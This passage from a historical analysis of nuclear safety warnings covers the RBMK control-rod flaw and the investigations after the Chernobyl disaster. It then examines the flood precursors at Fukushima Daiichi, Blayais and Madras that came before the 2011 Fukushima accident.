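In his letter, Cherkashov gave reasons for the widespread view that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The effect appeared only when rods started from the very top and the neutrons were concentrated low in the core. In normal operation, up to a few dozen rods were partly inserted, and in a scram these would reduce reactivity at once and mask the effect of the others. He added that no scram of all the rods together had ever shown a rise.

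Past scrams showed that the system worked with the number of partly inserted rods present at the time, but they were weak evidence of how it would work in a core with hardly any. The claim that no scram had ever shown a power rise may also have been wrong. V. P. Volkov, who led a Kurchatov Institute group on the safety of RBMK plants, wrote in 1987 that the plants had repeatedly recorded unusual alarms for high or fast-rising power after scrams, and that the power ministry had not demanded thorough investigations. The Shteynberg commission quotes him without giving dates or readings, so the alarms suggest that scrams had raised power but don't prove it.

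Engineers worked out how strongly the effect depended on the ORM only after the disaster, in research that the Shteynberg commission summarises:

| ORM when the scram begins | Calculated effect of the scram |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strongly negative reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Less than 1β of negative reactivity in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Positive reactivity for the first eight seconds |

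The dimensions of the rods explain the pattern. The calculation represented an ORM of 30 by about 100 rods, each lowered 1.4 metres into the core. These rods had already displaced the 1.25 metres of water beneath them, and their absorbers had passed the region at the top of the core where they had little effect. With an ORM of 7, most rods still had to displace the water and pass through that region, and in eight seconds they could travel 3.2 metres. The scram was already weak at an ORM of 15, the lowest the operating rules allowed. No one at Chernobyl had these figures in 1986. The commission doubted that the designers knew them either, because it found it hard to believe that designers who knew them would have relied on a written rule to maintain the margin.

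A reactor could also reach the dangerous state without anyone planning anything unusual. In the commission's example, a reactor was running at full power with a permitted ORM of 26 rods when a fault triggered an automatic cutback to 200 or 300 megawatts, about what the plant needed to run itself. An hour later, xenon could have brought the ORM below 15 rods, and a shutdown at that point could have caused the same kind of accident as on 26 April. No rule limited how long a reactor could run at that power level.

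Unit 4 was in much the same state on the night of the disaster. Later calculations put its ORM at 6 to 8 rods, and the water entering the core was only about 3 °C below boiling. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the conditions thought impossible had occurred in almost every detail.

However, one of Cherkashov's conditions, that the neutrons be concentrated low in the core, was not met. The neutron distribution had two peaks, the upper one larger, with heavy xenon poisoning between them. The two halves of the core were behaving almost as separate reactors. According to the IAEA's advisers, rods entering the core in that state could cause a power surge in the lower half regardless of the power distribution just before. Someone who had read the notice and could see the power distribution that night might therefore have wrongly concluded that a scram was safe.

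### What became of the remedies

The commissions that oversaw the 1983 startups had made their own proposals, which overlapped with those of the Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET. The table lists the main proposals and what happened to them, according to the IAEA's advisers and the Soviet reports published with INSAG-7.

| Proposal | By April 1986 | After the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the displacers off the automatic-control rods with short links | Done | Not needed again |
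| Allow no more than 150 fully raised rods, with the others at least 0.5 m into the core | Not in the operating rules | Engineers reset the upper stops so that rods stayed 1.2 m into the core |
| Give operators guidance on the order in which to raise rods | Not in the operating rules | Plants revised their operating instructions |
| Lengthen the link to remove the water below the displacer | Not done | New rods had no lower water column and had longer absorbers |
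| Use rods without displacers, in channels cooled by a thin film of water | Not done | The new fast shutdown system used film cooling |
| Add more shortened rods that enter from below | Not done | Engineers raised their number to 32 |
| Reduce the height of the core from 7 m to 6 m | Not done | Not among the measures adopted |

The only completed remedy covered a small part of the problem. The automatic-control rods had the longest column of water beneath them, but INSAG-7 lists only 12 rods without displacers among the 211 in Unit 4. The manual rods, which numbered 139 according to Nuclear Engineering International, mattered most on 26 April.

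Film cooling, the option with the longest history, runs a thin layer of water down the channel wall while the rod moves through gas, so there is no column of water to push out and little to slow the rod. The RBMK's technical design originally included it, but the designers dropped it because they had not tested it enough. By 1984 Cherkashov thought they had the experience to return to it, and they did so after the disaster. Full-scale tests at Ignalina and Leningrad in 1987 and 1988 confirmed that 24 film-cooled rods could remove more than 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds.

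Two events in 1984 were obvious occasions to adopt at least the cheaper measures. The operating rules in force for Chernobyl Units 3 and 4 in 1986 dated from 1984, the year of the notice, but lacked the 150-rod limit. The second occasion came on 28 December 1984, when a council of specialists from several ministries approved a programme to bring existing RBMK-1000 units partly into line with safety standards. The Shteynberg commission found that the experts behind the programme had ignored some of the reactor characteristics that mattered in the 1986 accident, though it did not specify which.

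### Whether the limit of 150 raised rods would have been enough

The limit was the easiest remedy to adopt, since it needed only a change to the rules, but it was badly chosen. Unit 4 had 187 rods that entered from above. With 150 of them fully raised, the other 37 had to be at least half a metre into a core 7 metres high. By length, that equals between two and three full rods. The Shteynberg commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed the limit with an ORM of 3 to 5, far below the existing minimum of 15 and lower than the margin on the night of the disaster. A rod lowered by half a metre still had 0.75 metres of water beneath its displacer, so the reactor could have met the new limit and still gained reactivity from a scram.

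The crew would have narrowly broken the limit. According to a reconstruction by Soviet experts, about 165 of the 211 rods were at zero depth at 01:22:30, just over a minute before the scram, and fewer than 30 were half a metre or more into the core. To comply, the crew would have needed to lower at least ten or so more rods by half a metre each. Measured by rod length, this would have used up less than one rod's worth of reactivity, so they could probably have complied and continued the test.

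A better argument for the limit is that it would have come with a reason. Operators already had a minimum ORM, but they ran below it for hours on 25 April, believing that it concerned how evenly power was distributed. A rule stating that too many raised rods could make the scram cause a power surge would have been much harder to ignore. The Shteynberg commission thought that operators who understood the danger might have refused to be responsible for protecting the reactor in this way. But that benefit would have come from the explanation, not from the number 150. If the plants had received the limit without an explanation, operators would probably have followed it no better than they followed the minimum of 15.

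Less than a month and a half after the disaster, engineers announced that they would reset the upper stops so that the rods could no longer leave the core completely. This measure did not rely on the operators. Stopping the rods 1.2 metres into the core left only about 5 centimetres of water below each displacer. The engineers could have made the same adjustment in 1984, without waiting for new rods.

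Whether this would have saved Unit 4 depends on how much of the surge came from the rods. Power had not yet risen when the operator pressed the emergency button. Soviet and American calculations suggest that the slowing pumps had by then added very little reactivity, and that rods could have cancelled it by entering the core no more than 1.4 metres. If the calculations are right, rods without the flaw would probably have shut the reactor down. NIKIET's analysts disagreed in 1990. They accepted that the rods had shifted power to the bottom of the core, but calculated that the local surges were too small to destroy the fuel, and looked for an additional cause, such as failing pumps. The Shteynberg commission rejected this conclusion because the methods behind it were not reliable enough, and noted that nobody had shown quantitatively that any such cause had contributed.

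NIKIET had an interest in the answer, but the other calculations were uncertain too. A second group of Soviet experts, chaired by A. A. Abagyan, compared three computer models of the scram in a report that the IAEA also published with INSAG-7. Power rose to about 3.5 times its starting level in NIKIET's model, 9 times in another and 80 times in the Kurchatov Institute's. None of the three reproduced the alarms for high and fast-rising power that the plant recorded three seconds after the scram button was pressed. When the experts ran the models again with the changes made to the reactor since 1986, it shut down quickly enough. Those changes included extra absorbers and a lower void coefficient, so the result does not show what better rods alone would have achieved.

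## 1986 to 1992: how the Soviet warnings came to light and why they had not been acted on

On 1 May 1986, five days after Unit 4 exploded, Kurchatov Institute specialist V. P. Volkov told the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that badly designed control rods and a large positive void coefficient, not the operators, had caused the disaster. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. The Soviet Union did not admit the rod flaw abroad until the autumn of 1987, and the IAEA's advisers revised their own assessment of the accident only in 1992.

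### How the operators came to carry the blame

The Shteynberg commission later traced how the official version took shape. On 5 May a commission under A. G. Meshkov, first deputy head of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design, attributed the surge to an interruption in the cooling water flow. By the end of the month the pumps' designers and two other institutes had found no support for this. The pumps had come closest to failing about 40 seconds before the surge, and even then they had some margin left. The Ministry of Power ran the Chernobyl plant, and eight of its experts, including A. A. Abagyan, then wrote an addendum listing the causes. It put the faulty rods first and also included the positive void coefficient, the low ORM and the poor information given to operators.

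A council of specialists from several ministries, chaired by Aleksandrov, settled the matter at two meetings in June. According to the commission, the council gave too little attention to calculations that pointed to the design and attributed the accident entirely to staff errors. Each of the two ministries had reason to blame the other. Volkov's letter deserves more weight because he was accusing his own institute's reactor.

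Soviet scientists presented their account to the IAEA in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986, blaming "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. They disclosed the positive void coefficient but not the flaw in the rods. Dyatlov (1991) mentions in *How it was* that the delegation included Abagyan, who had signed the addendum about the rods three months earlier.

The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible and did not try to construct alternatives. They had no evidence for judging the rules that the operators had supposedly broken. In their first report, INSAG-1, published in September, they cautioned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

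### How outsiders found the rod effect

The data that the Soviet scientists had brought to Vienna soon cast doubt on their explanation. Just before the surge, power in the core peaked near the top and bottom, where the fuel had burned less and the void coefficient was therefore smaller. Some Western analysts could not reproduce the published surge with this smaller coefficient, so they looked for another source of reactivity. They found the positive scram effect of the control rods, which was enough to produce a severe surge when added to the effect of the steam. The IAEA's advisers believed that Western analysts were the first to propose this publicly.

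Investigators at the Kurchatov Institute had reached the same conclusion in 1986. They compared 13 explanations, including sabotage and a hydrogen explosion, with the plant's recordings, and only the effect of the graphite displacers matched them. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another IAEA conference in Vienna in autumn 1987, but their paper still supported the official account of the cause.

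The Soviet nuclear regulator set up the Shteynberg commission in February 1990. The commission's report and that of Abagyan's working group appeared in 1991. Abagyan's group included the directors of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute. The committee that approved the group's report included Cherkashov, who had signed the 1984 notice about the rods.

Both groups named the void coefficient and the rods as main factors. They disagreed about responsibility:

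- **Compliance.** Abagyan's group wrote that Unit 4 met the safety standards of the late 1960s and early 1970s. The Shteynberg commission found that the design broke nine articles of the 1974 nuclear safety rules, which a resolution of July 1975 had expressly applied to it.
- **Safety in normal use.** Abagyan's group held that the reactor was safe in every authorised condition and in every accident its designers had planned for. The commission answered that a large pipe break could have caused an equally serious disaster.
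- **The turbine test.** Abagyan's group cited plant procedures that required the designers' approval for changes to reactor systems. The commission pointed out that the national safety rules did not require plant managers to get outside approval for such a test.

The IAEA's advisers sided with the commission on compliance, concluding that the plant fell well short of the standards in force when it was designed. But their summary of the causes was close to that of Abagyan's group: the physics of the reactor, the design of its rods and the state the staff had put it in. Shteynberg and Abagyan both served on the working group for the revision.

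### What INSAG-7 withdrew and what it kept

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They broke a ban on running below 700 megawatts of heat | No such ban existed, though there should have been one |
| Their error caused the fall in power to 30 megawatts | The cause is unknown |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so. It did not affect the accident, but leaving the system off for hours showed a poor attitude to safety |
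| They blocked a turbine signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner by triggering the scram |
| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | A second level of protection still worked |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No rule forbade it, although the flow through some pumps was too high |
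| They let the ORM fall too low | Upheld, but the low ORM mattered because it raised the void coefficient and made the scram dangerous |

The IAEA's advisers did not retract INSAG-1 as a whole, and they still considered critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". They most harshly criticized the decision to change the test on the spot. When the crew could not reach the planned 700 megawatts, they went ahead at 200, with the reactor far from its intended condition. The advisers also argued that any responsible operator should have known not to raise almost all the rods, since even sound rods work slowly from that position. The Shteynberg commission's report weakens this argument by noting that operators of the other main Soviet reactor type were allowed to raise their manual rods fully.

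A Soviet psychological laboratory had also studied the Chernobyl staff, before and after the accident, and found them typical of the country's nuclear operators. If a typical crew could destroy the reactor while trying to meet a routine target, replacing that crew would not have removed the danger.

### Dyatlov's defence

Dyatlov had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room that night. He accepted that the staff had made one mistake in overlooking the fall in the ORM. He thought they had little chance of noticing it, because the calculation was too slow to be useful while conditions were changing, and an operator at low power might have to make 1,000 adjustments an hour. He denied nearly all the other charges, and the IAEA's advisers later accepted much of what he said about the rules.

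Dyatlov's account of the last minute also differs from the popular picture of a crew reacting to an emergency. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International, he recalled that the control room was quiet, with no alarms, and that the shift foreman told the operator to shut the reactor down as planned. The foreman should have given the order when the test began, but Dyatlov believed this would only have made the explosion happen 36 seconds earlier. The Shteynberg commission could not establish why the operator pressed the shutdown button, but it found no rise in power beforehand, which is consistent with Dyatlov's account.

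Dyatlov overstated the case when he concluded that the design was the "sole reason" for the disaster. By his own account, the reactor became especially dangerous when the ORM was low, and the crew had let it fall. He suggested that it might still have been above 15 rods at the end, but later calculations put it at about half that. He also wrote that the crew chose 200 megawatts because the test needed no more, whereas the IAEA's advisers attributed the choice to the crew's failure to reach 700. His better argument was that operators will always make mistakes, and that the crew's mistake would have caused an unplanned shutdown at worst in a reactor that met the Soviet rules.

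### The remedies of June 1986

The main technical measures were ready less than a month and a half after the disaster, according to the Shteynberg commission.

| Measure | Purpose or effect |
|---|---|
| Put 30 extra absorbers in the core, later 80 or more | Lowered the void coefficient |
| Raise the normal ORM to 43–48 rods and the minimum from 15 to 30 | Kept enough rods in the core for a scram to work at once, and lowered the void coefficient |
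| Reset the upper stops so that rods stayed 1.2 metres into the core | Left almost no water for the graphite to push out |
| Increase the number of shortened rods from 21 to 32 and restrict their movement | Provided more absorber from below |
| Recalculate the ORM every 5 minutes instead of every 15 | Gave operators a more current figure |
| Ban running the four main pumps below 700 megawatts | Helped keep water from entering the core close to boiling |

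Other changes took longer. Engineers cut the time to insert the ordinary rods from 18 seconds to 12, displayed the ORM in the control room and required two keys to bypass the emergency protection. The plants also began to switch to fuel with 2.4 per cent uranium-235 to make up for the neutrons that the extra absorbers captured.

The absorbers and the higher ORM reduced the effect of losing all the water from about +5β to about +1β. The new fast shutdown system removed a little over 2β, so it could outweigh that effect only after the reduction. If engineers had built the same system when the Kurchatov Institute asked for a faster scram in 1976, it might have stopped a surge early, but it could not have offset 5β, so a complete repair also required the absorbers and the higher ORM.

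The Shteynberg commission took the speed of the announcement as confirmation that the designers had understood the dangers and knew how to reduce them. The claim that they knew how to reduce the dangers is convincing. In 1977 engineers had proposed using the shortened rods in a scram, in 1983 engineers had proposed limiting how far rods could be raised, and the first RBMK cores had contained extra absorbers. But by June 1986 the accident had shown the designers which weaknesses were urgent, so the speed of their response is poor evidence of how well they had understood the danger before.

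### Testing the explanations

Secrecy is a good explanation for how the Leningrad accident was handled, since the Ministry of Medium Machine Building kept its causes to itself, but a poor one for the inaction over the control rods, because NIKIET wrote to the plants about them in 1984. Dyatlov suspected that the designers also kept quiet about the danger of a low operational reactivity margin (ORM) because they would have struggled to find operators if they had revealed it.

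The regulator's lack of independence also played a part. The Shteynberg commission noted that the State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety belonged to the same ministry until 1984. The 1974 rules required designers to list every departure from the safety requirements and obtain the committee's permission. The safety report for Chernobyl Units 3 and 4 contained no list, yet the committee approved it in May 1975. Because the departures were not recorded, nobody worked out measures to compensate for them.

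However, two other state committees approved the same report, so a regulator outside the ministry would also have needed people who could check the physics. The IAEA's advisers were sure that an independent technical review would have exposed the flaws. The Western analysts' work gives this some support, because they worked out the rod effect from limited data within about a year. But they were trying to explain a known explosion, so a reviewer in 1980 would have had less reason to look for the effect.

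Pressure for output shaped the reactor from the start. A 1967 comparison of three designs for Chernobyl ranked the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds, but its equipment was easiest to obtain. The designers accepted a high void coefficient to burn the fuel for longer. Because the grid depended heavily on the plants, they planned controlled power reductions for most emergencies instead of the usual full scram. In one case they left operators to switch a protection setting by hand because an automatic switch would have caused complete shutdowns. Bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to put production first. These pressures help to explain why expensive remedies were delayed, but not why nobody reset the rods' upper stops or sent operators a clear warning.

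The designers could not calculate how a runaway would develop because their computer models were too weak, but that does not explain why they did not restrict the reactor further after measurements contradicted the design.

A failure by the designers to calculate the consequences therefore fits the evidence better than ignorance or a knowing gamble. The Shteynberg commission took this view. Dyatlov, who had every reason to accuse the designers of worse, thought they lacked "a clear notion" of the danger, because otherwise their inaction made no sense. Even the Soviet paper for the 1986 Vienna meeting argued that the large number of control rods made up for their slowness.

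**Reliance on written rules** made this misunderstanding seem harmless. In 1990 A. K. Kalugin of the Kurchatov Institute wrote that years of accident-free operation of military reactors had convinced Soviet specialists that correct instructions guaranteed safety. But the Chernobyl instructions wrongly omitted the ORM from the list of important parameters to control at every power level. Their chapter on planned shutdowns, the procedure the crew were carrying out on 25 April, did not require anyone to monitor the ORM either.

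### What the KGB knew

A secret KGB report shows that concern about the RBMK had spread beyond the nuclear ministries by 1983. A. I. Samoilov, who headed a department of the KGB's Moscow office, called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous in the country in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983). The passage about the three plants was underlined. The report is dated 20 May 1983, six months before the measurements at Ignalina.

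He described the danger of a break in a main cooling pipe and estimated that the water would escape in 10 to 25 seconds. He complained that the older units had no emergency flooding of the core and no protective shell, though engineers could not practically add a shell to an RBMK. He did not mention the void coefficient, the control rods or any danger at low power. The list of units without emergency flooding included Chernobyl 1 and 2. Unit 4, which had not yet started up, did have an emergency cooling system, but the IAEA's advisers concluded that it made no difference in 1986. A shell might have reduced the release, but the Shteynberg commission thought there had been too little research to say.

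The document lists no recipient, so it does not show what the political leadership knew. If senior officials read it, they learned that the RBMK was unusually dangerous but not how Unit 4 would fail. They would have had grounds to order an independent review, which might have identified that failure mechanism.

The evidence of what the leaders knew is clearer for the weeks after the disaster. Volkov wrote to them in May 1986 explaining the role of the control rods, and the government's commission had received reports of the design defects by early June. The account later presented in Vienna still blamed the staff, although the leaders already had this information.

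### Hidden, not understood or postponed

A warning can fail because the people who need it never receive it, don't understand it, or understand the danger but delay fixing it. In the Soviet cases, the reason often depends on whose knowledge is being considered.

The warning from the Leningrad accident was hidden from the staff at Chernobyl. Samoilov's report was also hidden, at least from the plants' operators and the public, though it would have told them little about the rods. For the designers, the Leningrad accident was a postponed warning, because the ministry did not press ahead with the work its specialists recommended in 1976.

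The measurements of the void coefficient and NIKIET's study of 1980 were warnings that people received without understanding how much they mattered.

The 1982 accident at Chernobyl Unit 1 was also a warning, although less could be learned from it. Abagyan's group apparently meant this accident and the one at Leningrad when they described two incidents that each almost totally destroyed a fuel channel, one after power became unevenly distributed and the other after cooling was interrupted. As late as 1991, they stressed that the neighbouring channel tubes had survived, and called the rupture of many channels at once relatively unlikely.

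The rod finding failed in all three ways. Operators never heard of it, and plant managers received a notice that gave them little reason for alarm. Specialists at the Kurchatov Institute understood the danger well enough to ask in December 1983 for an immediate limit on raised rods. The institute was well placed to press for the change because it had issued the standard operating procedures for RBMK-1000 plants a year earlier, according to the Shteynberg commission's bibliography. NIKIET announced that it would impose a limit but never did.

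## 1991 to 2005: floods at Fukushima Daiichi, Blayais and Madras

In August 1990, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission revised its design guide for reactors. The revised guide required plants to be able to shut down and cool their reactors safely during a short station blackout. According to its commentary, designers did not need to consider a long one, because crews could restore the power lines or repair the generators. Miyasaka (2021), who had worked at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, points out in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* that the short-blackout requirement repeated the one in the 1977 guide. In October 1991, seawater reached an emergency generator at Fukushima Daiichi.

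### Generators in the basement

The leak occurred in October 1991 at Unit 1, the oldest of the plant's six reactors. Former employees described it publicly in December 2011. By their account, a corroded pipe let seawater into the turbine building, the water disabled one of the unit's emergency generators, and TEPCO responded by fitting doors to keep water out of the generator rooms. They were speaking 20 years later, after a flood had wrecked the plant, so the details are less certain than those of the later floods abroad.

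The generators stayed where they were, although doors may hold back a leak from a pipe. TEPCO's application to build Unit 1, submitted in July 1966, had included a drawing with the emergency generator on the ground floor of the turbine building, but the builders put it in the basement. This discrepancy appears in 千葉地方裁判所's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求事件* (2019), the Chiba District Court's judgment on claims by people who had fled the 2011 disaster. According to the judgment, by the time of the disaster Units 1, 3 and 5 had all their emergency generators in turbine-building basements, and Units 2 to 5 had their main emergency switchboards in turbine-building basements too.

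By 2011 TEPCO had also installed three air-cooled generators at ground level, for Units 2, 4 and 6. These did not depend on the seawater pumps. But the generators for Units 2 and 4 stood in a building whose basement held switchboards for those units, and the tsunami flooded the ground around Units 1 to 4 to a depth of 1.5 to 5.5 metres.

Yukiteru Naka, a former General Electric employee who helped to design and operate three of the reactors, told The Japan Times (2011) after the disaster that many colleagues had wondered since at least the mid-1980s why the generators and batteries were still in the basements. Firmer evidence shows that staff at the plant later took flooding inside the buildings seriously. In the late 1990s an engineering group there drafted plans to protect against internal flooding and fire, but could not carry them through, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident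 Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). It is unclear whether the 1991 leak prompted those plans.

The leak gave TEPCO direct evidence that water in a turbine building could disable emergency power. It was not evidence that the sea could flood the whole site, and an engineer could reasonably have treated it as a plumbing problem.

### The storm at Blayais

Eight years later, a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France from outside. Its four reactors stand on swampy ground beside the Gironde estuary, 50 kilometres north-west of Bordeaux. According to *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007), the ground was 4.5 metres above the French sea-level reference, and the dyke reached 5.2 metres facing the estuary and 4.75 metres on the other sides. Électricité de France (EDF), the plant's operator, had already concluded in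 the late 1990s that the dyke was too low and planned to raise it to 5.7 metres in 2002.

On the evening of 27 December 1999, winds of 180 to 200 kilometres an hour drove water up the estuary on a rising tide. Miyasaka records that the Blayais plant lost one of its grid supplies at 19:30 and that Units 2 and 4 also lost their main lines, so their emergency generators took over. Around 21:30, water began to wash over the dyke.

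The designers had allowed for high water but not for large waves on top of it. The waves that night were 1.5 to 2 metres high. The crest of a 2-metre wave rises about a metre above the average water level, so water could spill over the dyke while the estuary was still well below the top. The extra half metre EDF had planned would have kept out some of the water, though perhaps not all.

The water was only about 30 centimetres deep in the north-west corner of the site. But the metal and concrete covers on the cable and pipe trenches were not watertight, so water ran into the trenches and from there into underground galleries that almost surrounded the buildings. In Unit 1 it burst open a fire door between a gallery and the electrical building, then followed pipes through the walls into the basement of the fuel building, which housed emergency pumps. It entered Unit 2 through the connected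 electrical building and other galleries. Vial and Rebour estimate that 100,000 cubic metres flooded the area around these two units. Units 3 and 4 largely escaped the flooding because of the layout of the galleries.

IAEA's *Detailed Description of Relevant Operating Experience*, an annex to its report on Fukushima, lists what the flood disabled and what kept working:

| System | Purpose | Condition after the flood |
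|---|---|---|
| Essential service water | Carries heat away from the reactor's auxiliary systems | Unit 1 lost one of its two sets of pumps; a single pump from the other set could carry the whole load |
| Low-pressure safety injection | Refills the reactor after a pipe break | Unavailable in Units 1 and 2 |
| Containment spray | Cools the containment after a pipe break | Unavailable in Units 1 and 2 |
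| Electrical switchboards | Distribute power to equipment | Some unavailable |
| Emergency feedwater | Supplies the steam generators, which remove decay heat | Worked throughout |

The safety injection and spray pumps would have been needed mainly if a pipe had also broken. Without a break, the steam generators could remove the reactors' decay heat. The emergency feedwater system had three pumps, one driven by steam instead of electricity, and any one was enough. The IAEA cites an estimate that if the whole system had failed, the staff of Unit 1 would have had more than 10 hours to act before the core melted.

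Even so, they would have had to act under bad conditions. Floodwater and fallen trees blocked the roads until about 02:00. Few of the drainage pumps had an emergency power supply, and the storm had caused both the flood and the loss of grid power. It took the crew until 4 January to get one safety injection pump and one spray pump working again in each of the two units. The French authorities rated the event at Level 2 on INES.

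### How France recalculated its floods

A French flood protection rule from 1984 required the ground beneath a plant's safety buildings to be at least as high as the design flood. Operators also had to close every path by which water could enter essential rooms below ground. Plants built earlier on lower ground still had to seal those paths and needed additional protection. The operator built the dyke at Blayais under this rule, but the plant's galleries connected with the reactor buildings through openings that were not watertight. When the storm arrived, the rule had therefore required part of the remedy for 15 years.

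The design flood for a coastal plant was the highest astronomical tide plus the storm surge expected once in 1,000 years, which was about 2 metres on French coasts. Engineers estimated this surge by extrapolating from the highest surges on record. The regulators accepted that French records were too short to estimate anything rarer. They relied instead on the fact that a 1,000-year surge is unlikely to coincide with the highest tide, which makes the combination rarer than the surge alone, although nobody calculated by how much.

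This reasoning fails for waves, because the same storm produces both the surge and the waves. When an extreme surge arrives, large waves are likely too, so the combination is nearly as probable as the surge itself. Leaving waves out would matter little only if they occurred independently of surges, since the two would then very rarely coincide. Failures of backup generators in a shared basement are not independent either.

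From March 2000, EDF, the regulator and its technical institute reviewed every site. They identified 13 natural and mechanical causes of flooding, of which the 1984 rule had covered only five. The additions included wind waves, heavy rain, rising groundwater and burst cooling pipes. They then drew up 21 hazards, many of them combinations. On the coast, they added the waves expected once in 100 years to the existing design flood. For rivers, where high winds and high water have no direct connection, they combined the same waves with a slightly milder flood. Vial and Rebour report the results for the country's 19 nuclear sites:

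| Problem | Sites affected | Main response by 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Water over the ground around the reactor buildings, from rivers, dams or the sea | 10 | New or stronger dykes and watertight walls |
| Loss of grid power through flood or storm | 9 | Measures to prevent the loss or shorten it |
| Blocked roads | 8 | Procedures and warnings that allow for isolation |
| Flooding of equipment that filters cooling water | 6 | Surveillance and new procedures |
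| Heavy rain | 5 | Walls and larger drains |
| Failure of cooling-tower basins and similar structures | 3 | Concrete walls, still to be built |
| Sudden swelling of the water when pumps or valves operate | 1 | Walls around the pumping station |
| Debris blocking the water intakes of several reactors | All | New procedures and better equipment |

Besides raising defences, EDF created a watertight area at every plant around the underground parts of the buildings needed for a safe shutdown, and planned portable pumps for any water that still got in. Plants exposed to flooding received staged warning systems, so that staff could close openings, fill tanks and shut the reactors down before the water arrived. The emergency procedures now covered all the units on a site at once, and a simultaneous loss of grid power and the heat sink. According to Miyasaka, EDF also began preparing for a station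 blackout of three days instead of one.

This response was far more thorough than any the Soviet precursors received before 1986, but it was slow. In *Complementary safety assessments*, its analysis of the assessments EDF carried out after Fukushima, the French nuclear regulator ASN gave EDF until 2014, 15 years after the storm, to finish the protective works. ASN's inspectors found that several sites needed to manage their watertight areas better. EDF's assessments also showed that a flood slightly above the levels in the safety requirements could still cause a total loss of power. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect, because a small increase in the hazard causes a sudden collapse of protection.

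### The tsunami at Madras

The Madras Atomic Power Station stands on the coast at Kalpakkam, near Chennai in south-eastern India. India's Department of Atomic Energy once judged that "In India, tsunamis and seiches do not occur", as quoted in Outlook India's *DAE*, and therefore studied flooding only from cyclones. A seiche is a standing wave in an enclosed body of water. The seismologist Arun Bapat recalled telling the department in 1987 that Koodankulam, a proposed site farther south, was vulnerable to tsunamis, and said it ignored his advice. In 1999 Bapat and the tsunami expert Tad Murty published a paper that marked the site as a danger spot.

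On 26 December 2004 a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean. Unit 2 at Madras was at full power, while Unit 1 was in a long shutdown. A tunnel about half a kilometre long fed seawater from an offshore intake to the pump house, whose floor was about 2.5 metres above mean sea level and 2 metres below the main buildings. As the sea rose, the pump house flooded and all but one of its seawater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and the remaining pump cooled the plant's equipment until debris clogged the screen that filtered its water and it failed too. The staff then switched to the firefighting water system for cooling.

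According to the IAEA, the plant kept its grid power throughout, and the staff started the emergency generators only as a precaution. The reactor and turbine buildings were not damaged. Telephone and other links were badly affected, and the plant remained on emergency alert for about 35 hours. Unit 2 restarted on 1 January 2005.

The IAEA's *Risks to Nuclear Reactors Scrutinized in Tsunami's Wake* (2005) reported that the event was rated 0 on INES, meaning "no safety significance". It mentioned that water had entered the pump house and shut the plant down, but not that the plant had lost its seawater pumps. A reader would have learned mainly that a nuclear plant had withstood a great tsunami. The article also quoted S. N. Ahmad, an official of the Department of Atomic Energy, as saying that tsunamis were taken into account in choosing sites and designs. His claim is hard to reconcile with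 the department's earlier statement.

The review of the event in India led to recommendations that look very relevant to Fukushima:

- stronger outer defences against tsunami waves, and a tsunami warning system
- better communications and better procedures for floods at coastal plants
- moving some equipment above the maximum flood level, including diesel-driven fire pumps and a new uninterruptible power supply
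- mobile air-cooled generators, and battery-powered readings for the most important instruments
- revised national design requirements for coastal sites

The IAEA does not date the individual recommendations, and two of the Indian documents it cites were written after the Fukushima disaster. Some of the closest matches, such as the mobile generators, may therefore be lessons from Fukushima that Japan could not have used in 2005.

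### What the floods had in common with 2011

| | Blayais, 1999 | Madras, 2004 | Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the flood | Storm, tide and waves | Tsunami | Tsunami |
| Water around the main buildings | About 30 cm in one corner of the site | Only on roads beside the turbine building | 1.5 to 5.5 m at Units 1 to 4 |
| Grid power | Partly lost | Kept | Lost |
| Emergency generators | Supplied Units 2 and 4 | Running but not needed | 11 of the 12 in service failed |
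| Cooling from the sea or estuary | Reduced at Unit 1 | All seawater pumps lost in the end | Lost |

Of the two foreign floods, the one at Blayais offered the more important lesson for a Japanese operator. A single flood crossed a defence that met the rules, ran through underground passages into rooms containing safety equipment, and disabled several systems in two reactors, while the storm also cut power lines. Fukushima Daiichi also had essential equipment in basements, and its reactors stood side by side on the same low ground.

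The French plant was still far from a meltdown. Its generators remained available, and its feedwater pumps could remove the decay heat. The staff also knew that a storm was under way, and the plant had lost a power line two hours before the water came over the dyke. At Fukushima, 49 minutes passed between the earthquake and the larger wave. To foresee the Fukushima disaster from the events at Blayais, an engineer would have had to imagine much deeper water and a complete loss of power.

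The Madras flood showed only that a tsunami could cut a plant off from its heat sink. Japanese engineers had some reason to think this tolerable, because the plant had recovered within a week and its main buildings had stayed dry, even though they stood on much lower ground than Fukushima Daiichi Units 1 to 4, which were at 10 metres.

But that reassurance depended on Madras keeping its grid power. The seawater pumps at Fukushima Daiichi stood on ground only 4 metres above the local reference level, and they also cooled ten of the plant's 13 emergency generators. A tsunami could have flooded the pumps without reaching the main buildings. If the earthquake had also cut the power lines, Units 1, 3 and 5 would soon have lost their own generators and needed power from their neighbours' air-cooled generators. TEPCO had arranged for some units to share generators by 2002, so a meltdown would not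 have been inevitable. Still, anyone who applied the Madras event to the layout of Fukushima Daiichi could have seen that a tsunami of 10 metres or less could disable the pumps and threaten the power supply as well as the cooling.

### How the news reached Japan

News of the Blayais flood reached Japan quickly. Miyasaka cites a report in the Japanese edition of the trade journal Nucleonics Week dated 6 January 2000, ten days after the flood. French and German specialists presented their conclusions at a European conference the following year.

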